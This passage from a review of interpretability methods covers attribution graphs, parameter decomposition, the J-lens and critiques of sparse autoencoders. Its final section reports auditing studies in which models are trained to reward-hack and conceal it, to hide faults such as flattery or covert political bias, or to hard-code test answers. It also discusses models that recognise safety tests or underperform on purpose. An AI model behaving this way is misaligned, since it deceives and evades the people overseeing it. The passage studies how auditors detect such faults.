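Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs in bulk. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. When they made the same change in the model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The cross-layer design may add errors. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, a pattern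 that the cross-layer graph hides.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graphs often fail because they don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.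 A reader who didn't already know what was missing could mistake either graph for a full explanation.

Other failures are easier to notice. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active features, though sometimes the important fact is that a feature is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph doesn't include them unless someone adds them.

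Researchers can mislabel a feature even when the graph's arrows are correct. In arithmetic, they can check a feature on every possible two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled one feature as "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that followed it in the examples, when it means "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Researchers can't check a feature about refusing a request this exhaustively. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. Feature splitting therefore affects these graphs as well as sparse autoencoders, and grouping the features by hand requires judgement.

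Researchers at EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations. It treats all the weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components. The goal, as stated in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), is for as few components as possible to be necessary and sufficient for the network's output on any given input. Components that meet this condition are candidates for the network's mechanisms.

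A layer with four weights is enough to show the idea. Suppose it multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that the network only ever meets multiples of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can split the matrix into two:

| Part | First row | Second row | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Component A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
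| Component B | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Each input needs only one component, and deleting the other doesn't change the output. Splitting the matrix by columns would also give parts that add up to the original, but each input would need both parts. Components A and B are directions in the space of all weights, much as features are directions in activation space. Each component involves all four weights, so neither is a group of individual weights.

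*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and tried it on three toy models, including the model of superposition described in the previous section. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found that version impractical because it took too much computation and small changes in its settings could spoil the result. Their replacement worked on slightly larger and more complex networks and came closer to the toy models' known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from October 2026, presents a further version, adversarial parameter decomposition.

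Outside toy models, nobody knows the right components, and a decomposition can look better than it is. Suppose we add a matrix C and its negative, −C, to the table as two more components. The total is still correct, and deleting both changes nothing, so neither seems necessary for any input. But deleting only one can change the output completely. A good test therefore has to delete the supposedly unnecessary components in many combinations and amounts, not just all at once.

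### Descriptions in words

Some researchers train a language model to describe activation vectors directly. They collect vectors from texts whose properties they know. They insert each vector into the describing model's activations, ask a question such as which language the text is in, and train the model to answer correctly. They then use it on vectors for which nobody knows the answer. The description can be a whole sentence, so it isn't limited to the entries of a dictionary.

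A fluent description may come more from the describing model than from the vector. Given an activation from the word "Dallas", the describing model might mention Texas because it has learned where Dallas is, even if the original network had not yet computed the state. Replacing the vector with one from another text shows whether the description depends on the vector at all, but it wouldn't catch this error. To catch it, researchers have to change the supposed "Texas" content in the original network and see whether the network's answer changes.

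*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The method doesn't require training a model to describe activations. This is easy to calculate at the last layer, because the model multiplies the residual stream there by a fixed matrix U to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, an older technique, also applies U to earlier layers, but these layers may represent the same concept along a different direction.

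The J-lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer. For a change at token t and its effect at token t′, the matrix of derivatives is ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t). Gurnee and colleagues average it over all t, all t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. The average, Jℓ, is a single matrix per layer, and the reading of an activation h is

softmax(U × norm(Jℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. Suppose that "spider" has the direction (0, 1) in a middle layer, that later layers on average turn this into (1, 0), and that U reads the word "spider" along (1, 0). The logit lens takes the inner product of (0, 1) and (1, 0) and gets 0. The J-lens first converts (0, 1) into (1, 0) and gets 1. Averaging over many contexts matters because in any one context the derivatives also reflect what the model is using the concept for at that moment.

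Each row of U × Jℓ is a direction for one token, so the rows form a dictionary whose entries are already labelled. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, combinations of these directions could give almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive coefficients. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

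### What the J-lens experiments found

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

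Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers calculate the answer from the concept. The difference in depth matters because the lens is derived from the activations' effects on output words, so changing its directions is expected to change the output. The "ant" direction might also partly encode "6", but in that case the two swaps should work at the same depth.

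A stronger control concerns whether the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations, and split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was small, with 6 to 7% of the variance for directions in the first experiment below and roughly 10 to 15% in the second. They then swapped concepts using each part separately:

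| What they swapped | Model names the new item when told to think of one | Model gives the new answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column counts a success when the new item is among the model's top five outputs, and the second counts one only when the new answer ranks first. The last row shows that the remainder's small effect came mostly from later layers that used it to put the concept back into the J-space.

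Some of the model's computation bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in the continuation task too, so seeing a word there doesn't establish that the model is using it. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment.

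The lens can also miss concepts, because it has directions only for single tokens and many concepts take several. Its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. This could be because the model doesn't yet have anything it could put into words, or because the lens can't find it. In a test of whether many operations can use the same direction, swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 cases. Swaps of number words worked poorly, possibly because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because its directions for them don't match the tokens.

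### What "global workspace" means here

The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space functions like such a workspace. The model can report what is in the J-space, bring a concept into it when instructed, reason with its contents and use one concept for many purposes, while most processing happens outside it.

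The researchers don't claim that the model is built like a brain. They found no clearly separate processors, and information moves once through the layers instead of circulating. The theory also predicts that the brain commits suddenly to one reading of an ambiguous input. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, its activations switched sharply from one to the other, starting about 38% of the way through the layers. They are unsure, however, whether the competition for the J-space is like the brain's.

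At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. Their questions also led to changes in the paper before publication, so their commentary is not a fully independent check.

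Conscious access in this sense concerns what information a system can use and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether it does. Suppressing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, but the effect was not specific to descriptions of itself. It also appeared when Claude described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years.

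## Testing sparse dictionaries against simple and random alternatives, 2025 and 2026

Up to 2024, the case for sparse autoencoders rested mainly on features that people could label and on edits that changed a model's output as the labels predicted. These results didn't rule out that a simpler method would do as well, or that the same procedure would also succeed on a network that had learned nothing. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested both possibilities, and theorists worked out when a single correct dictionary exists.

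### Against simpler methods

Researchers usually detect a concept in a model's activations by training a probe on the raw activation vectors. With a dictionary, they can instead pick the few features that best separate the labelled examples and train a classifier on those alone. If the features match concepts, this should help when examples are scarce or unreliable, because the classifier has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

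In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether dictionary probes improve on standard classifiers across 113 classification tasks. They made the tasks harder with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each task, they chose the standard classifier that did best on held-out examples, then chose again with dictionary probes included. The dictionary probes did best on some tasks, but including them didn't consistently improve the results. The researchers also used dictionaries to expose spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but got similar results with simple methods.

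Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A single dictionary feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and worked on similar new requests, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the dictionary had probably discarded some of the relevant information. Partly because of this result, the team cut back its research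 on sparse autoencoders.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well steering methods make a Gemma 2 model bring a given concept into its answer while still following the user's instruction. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average. Adding a difference-in-means vector (the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it) scored 0.24, and amplifying a dictionary feature scored 0.17. The concepts came from labels of the dictionary's own features, so a lack of suitable features can't explain the low score, though inaccurate labels might.

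Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that steering is two to three times as effective when features are chosen by their effect on the output rather than by when they are active. They reported that this makes it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Tripling a score of 0.17 would give 0.51, which is still well below the score for prompting.

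All three comparisons used concepts that had already been named. There is little reason to train a dictionary for such a task when a probe or a sentence in the prompt does it better. The comparisons are weaker evidence about whether the features belong to the network, because a dictionary could describe a layer's concepts correctly and still perform worse than a classifier trained for only one concept.

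### Dictionaries for random networks

Bricken and colleagues had tried their method on a one-layer model with shuffled weights and judged the features much poorer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison systematically, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each model:

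- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same random model, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

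Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features in each dictionary. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken's result. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and random versions.

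One possible explanation is that the text itself already has a sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of token directions, x = Dz. A layer of random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of different directions in the same sparse amounts z. A non-linear activation function complicates this, but in small experiments the sparse structure survived it and sometimes became clearer. A dictionary for a random network can therefore find a feature for the token "because", and the label will be correct. The feature just has nothing to do with what the network learned. In the control, a token has no direction of its own, so there is little to find.

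Heap and colleagues could still tell the trained and random models apart with a different measure. They took the passages on which each feature was most active and computed the entropy of its activity over different tokens. A feature active on only one token scores 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The noise control also had high entropy, so the measure isn't a direct test of abstraction.

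An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The January 2026 revision makes the narrower claim that some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but that a high average label score is not proof of learning.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They built three baselines:

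- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, a random projection decides which inputs favour each feature, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Most experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The researchers measured how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict which passages activate it, and how well a probe worked with only the best feature. They also tested causal editing by transferring some feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak in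 Paris. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, each baseline figure is the best of the three for that measure, and no single baseline matched the trained dictionary throughout. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features per token:

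| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Across several layers and two models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 of editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the dictionaries perform equally well.

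The soft-frozen dictionary can also learn a good deal, even though its directions stay near their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a large change, because two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which labels and probes depend on. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of those measures, and only about 30% of the features in that version had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

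Even so, the results make it hard to treat the measures as proof of discovery. When the researchers tightened the cosine limit from 0.8 to 0.95, scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 for one-feature probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Another problem with the editing score is that an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5, because it fails on the target but preserves everything else. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, trained dictionaries scored about 0.53, while a baseline that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about either dictionary from a close match on that layer.

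### Different runs, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Features also differed between seeds in other models and with several kinds of autoencoder. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the type Bricken and colleagues had used, were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete and universal list of what the model uses.

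One possible cause is that an autoencoder can reconstruct well after only small adjustments to its random starting directions, so those starting points influence which dictionary it learns. After 5% of its training, one autoencoder trained by Korznikov and colleagues already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they started.

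Someone studying a particular feature can retrain the dictionary and check whether the feature reappears. Retraining doesn't produce a complete list of features, because each new run may add some that earlier runs lacked.

### When there is only one dictionary

If two runs disagree, either training failed to find the right dictionary or there is no single right one. Leemann and colleagues had asked this about earlier concept methods. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, developed a general way to prove when a method has only one solution, and used it to derive a classic theorem about sparse dictionaries. The theorem has four assumptions:

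1. Every activation is exactly a weighted sum of concept directions, with no noise and nothing left over.
2. At most s concepts are present in any one activation.
3. Every combination of s concepts occurs, and their amounts vary freely, with no fixed relation between them.
4. Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others.

Any other dictionary that meets these assumptions and produces the same distribution of activations must have the same directions, though their order and scale may differ.

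The earlier example of car, red and sky in a layer of two neurons shows why the number is 2s. If only one concept is present at a time, all activations lie on three lines through the origin, and these lines give the three directions. Any two of the directions are independent, so the theorem applies with s = 1. If two concepts can be present together, the theorem requires four independent directions, but a plane has at most two. The activations now fill the plane, and (0, 1) can be "sky" or a mixture of "car" and "red".

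Real data probably violate several of the assumptions. Dictionaries always leave some reconstruction error, and some combinations of concepts are missing because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual sparse autoencoder has no guarantee of uniqueness because it does not impose the theorem's conditions, though users can check whether a finished dictionary meets them. The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of the distribution, which no finite sample provides, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique answer.

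### Artificial data with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations to test whether training finds the correct directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are independent, so the fourth assumption would hold for up to 50 concepts at a time. The amount of each direction used was always positive and the number of directions varied between activations, but the data came close to the theorem's conditions. They also gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

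When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so recovering them was possible. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which learns nested dictionaries of different sizes), explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match.

In a more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. The most common 8% of directions accounted for about 55% of all activity, and the rarest 57% for less than 2%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the directions with very little loss in reconstruction accuracy, so explained variance is a poor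 measure of how complete a dictionary is.

Dictionaries for language models may contain a different share of the true features than 7 to 9%, because the artificial features were independent and pointed in random directions, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how often each occurs. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, but it lost that advantage on Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one.

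### What the objective imposes

Even a perfectly trained autoencoder would distort some kinds of structure. Dorrell's analysis, which explains why general features fail to activate on inputs that more specific features cover, also applies to quantities that are rarely absent. Suppose a quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1, each on a third of the inputs. The dictionary can only add positive amounts to its constant b, and the sparsity penalty grows with those amounts. A single feature must start from b = −1 and add 0, 1 or 2, an average of 1. Two features that point in opposite directions can start from b = 0 and add 1, 0 or 1, an average of 0.67. The best dictionary therefore represents this one quantity as two features.

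Dorrell shows that, with a very small penalty, this split happens whenever the quantity is above its minimum more than half the time. Sun and colleagues had found such opposite pairs in dictionaries for Gemma 2 in 2025, and allowing negative amounts removed them. A researcher who found the two features might report two concepts where the network has one.

The objective also affects the direction of a feature that seems correct. If a dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the best "dog" direction tilts towards "labrador", even if the network encodes the two at right angles. Editing the "dog" feature then changes both. The objective handles other structures better. Dorrell's conditions allow features that vary independently, and mutually exclusive categories that are each absent at least half the time.

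The design of the encoder affects the angles as well. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the amounts of the two features. With a cosine of 0.5, two features that are never active together have an interaction of zero. If they are active together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 4 on those inputs, the interaction is 0.02. In experiments on Pythia-160M, autoencoders with tightly constrained encoders reduced the overlap mainly between features that were active together, while freer encoders left more of it. So when two features in a dictionary are perpendicular, this may be due to the autoencoder and not the network.

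### Concepts that are not single directions

A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, which limits the concepts it can detect. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of examples. They show that a finite group of features can be active together on exactly those examples if and only if no other example lies inside the concept's convex hull or arbitrarily close to it. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the examples and the straight line between any two points in the region.

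Suppose a layer represents temperature along a line. A feature can separate "hot" from the rest, but no feature can separate "extreme temperature" (very hot or very cold), because mild temperatures lie between the two extremes. Adding more features to the group doesn't help. A "hot" feature and a "cold" feature could together detect the concept, but the label "extreme temperature" would then not correspond to a single feature. The result is about which groups of features could exist and doesn't address whether training would find them.

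Many concepts seem to occupy curves or surfaces (manifolds). In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop and colours lie on a curved surface. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

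As a simple example of such a shape, suppose a layer represents the time of day as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). Four dictionary features, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small, fixed group of features accounts for the whole shape. A dictionary could instead have 24 features, one for each hour, which they call tiling. In a third case, dilution, many overlapping features together represent the shape and no small group is sufficient.

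In tests with 48 artificial shapes, the dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four features active at a time. Fewer active features broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and more led to dilution. The researchers then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a concept's shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions, so the researchers classify these dictionaries as diluted. For calendar years, some features tracked the last digit and were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade, so examining one feature alone would not reveal the timeline they form together.

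This gives defenders an answer to Paulo and Belrose. In the circle example, features at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees work exactly as well as the original four, and so does any other rotation. Two runs could choose these two different sets, whose closest members have a cosine of only 0.71, and both would describe the circle correctly. This geometry might also explain weak steering, because pushing along one feature moves the activation off the curve. Nobody knows how much of the instability it causes, and it can't explain failures on Korznikov's artificial data, where every concept was a single direction.

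Bhalla and colleagues tried to repair existing dictionaries by grouping their features afterwards. They used the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to separate direct links between features from links that arise only through other features. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked much worse. The researchers regard the method as a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups.

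### What the replies can defend

The new group for measurement uncertainty shows how Peng, Movva and colleagues think the method should be used. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), they accept the negative results on probing and steering but argue that these concern concepts people had already thought of. A dictionary can be useful for suggesting new concepts even if it is incomplete and another run would suggest different ones, as long as someone then checks the suggestions by other means.

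Anyone who accepts that defence can no longer hope to rule out dangerous behaviour with a complete list of features. Good reconstruction can't show that a list is complete, and neither can a second training run that finds different features.

Claims about individual features can still hold if researchers tested them on the original network. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This evidence didn't depend on an average label score. But as the editing results with partly random dictionaries show, a successful edit can establish that a group of features carries some information without establishing that each feature is a natural unit of the network.

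Better architectures might still recover such units. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training the three partly random baselines alongside any new design and repeating the comparison with several seeds. Bhalla and colleagues want methods that look for whole curves and surfaces from the start. Testing whether runs of such a method agree would require comparing the shapes the features form together instead of matching their directions one by one.

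## What extracted structure has been used for, 2025 and 2026

A dictionary that misses some features and changes between training runs could still be useful if it helped someone catch a dangerous model, repair a faulty one or learn some biology. Researchers had hoped for such results from the start, and by 2026 they had tried to achieve most of them, sometimes comparing the dictionary with a simpler method.

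### Searching for a hidden fault

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret fault, and other groups try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to reward-hack, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers instead of doing what users want, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

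ZME Science's *We Don't Know How AI Works* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described an exercise of this kind in an essay, and that some teams succeeded, especially when they used interpretability tools. Three successes are too few to establish how much those tools contributed. Two techniques from the game don't need access to activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in the other, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it in these other settings.

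A team that knows the answer can't play again, so games with people produce very little data. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, four for each of 14 faults, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each fault, two versions were trained on 3,000 example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the fault. Each pair was then trained not to admit the fault, one version with a milder form of training and the other with a stronger one.

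The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It finished with ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 runs for every combination of model and tool. These are some of the results over all models:

| Tool in addition to chat | Uses activations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | No | 58.0% |
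| Writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools were no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty adds the average difference between the activations for honest and dishonest answers. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

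Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model, but they helped with some individual faults. For example, one set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when someone mentioned a specific law. On the version that had learned this from documents and had the milder training, the agent found the fault in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them and found the fault in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with a model trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with two tools that used no activations.

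Agents sometimes missed a model's fault even when the feature labels were correct. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The dictionary had features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and didn't find the fault.

These results count against dictionaries as a tool for auditors, but the test was narrow. The agent saw only the features active on 50 general prompts, and a fault that appears only when the conversation turns to Russia might not activate any feature on those prompts. The dictionary was also ready-made for the ordinary Llama model, so it could not contain directions learned from the altered versions. A person who could choose the prompts and train a new dictionary might do better.

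The simpler tools also had limited success. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned their fault from documents, which may reproduce their training text. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another game, from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

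### Looking inside a model before release

Companies have used evidence from inside models to audit their own products. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite Anthropic's analysis of activations during its 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where interpretability supported a concrete, tested action. One concern in such audits is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a safety test and may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make a good score weak evidence of safety.

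Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves better on a safety test because it recognises the test. They find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, push the activations away from it and repeat the test. If the model now behaves worse, the first score was too favourable. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's research strategy, cites the evaluation-awareness result for Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that simple steering can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss.

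A direction of this kind can come from two sets of labelled prompts, much like a concept activation vector, so the check doesn't require a dictionary. But someone has to suspect in advance that the model recognises tests. A dictionary could prompt that suspicion by drawing attention to a feature nobody had thought to look for.

### Removing a concept

An auditor who has found a fault will want to repair it without retraining the whole model. Suppose that a classifier relies on a source tag to recognise horses, as in the photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied. In a layer of two neurons, "horse" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "tag" adds (0.8, 0.6), so a picture with one unit of each gives (1.8, 0.6). The obvious repair is to delete everything along the direction of the tag:

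(1.8, 0.6) − 1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The factor 1.8 is the inner product of the activation with the tag's direction. The tag has gone, but so has most of the horse. If later layers read "horse" along (1, 0), they now get 0.36 instead of 1. A better repair first measures the tag with a decoding direction that ignores the horse, (0, 1.67), which gives 1. It then subtracts one unit of the tag:

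(1.8, 0.6) − 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1, 0)

The second repair leaves the horse intact, but it needs both vectors for the tag, and finding the decoding direction requires knowing how the network encodes the horse. A dictionary could provide this information for many concepts at once. But if its "tag" direction is tilted towards a neighbouring concept, the repair will damage that concept.

Orgad and colleagues list several edits based on sparse autoencoders among the interventions that researchers have specified exactly and tested, but they describe surgical repair in general as not yet fully practical. For any such edit, they want evidence that it changes the target behaviour, does not change scores on unrelated standard tests, and works better than prompting or a small amount of fine-tuning. Comparing accuracy before and after the edit is not enough, because a repair can remove a shortcut and still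 do more harm than retraining on better data.

Some of the clearest gains have come from better data. Orgad and colleagues report that Agia and others (2025) used influence functions to find the demonstrations that were harming a robot's training, and that their robot achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Influence functions work on training examples and need no interpretable basis. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found badly labelled data without a dictionary.

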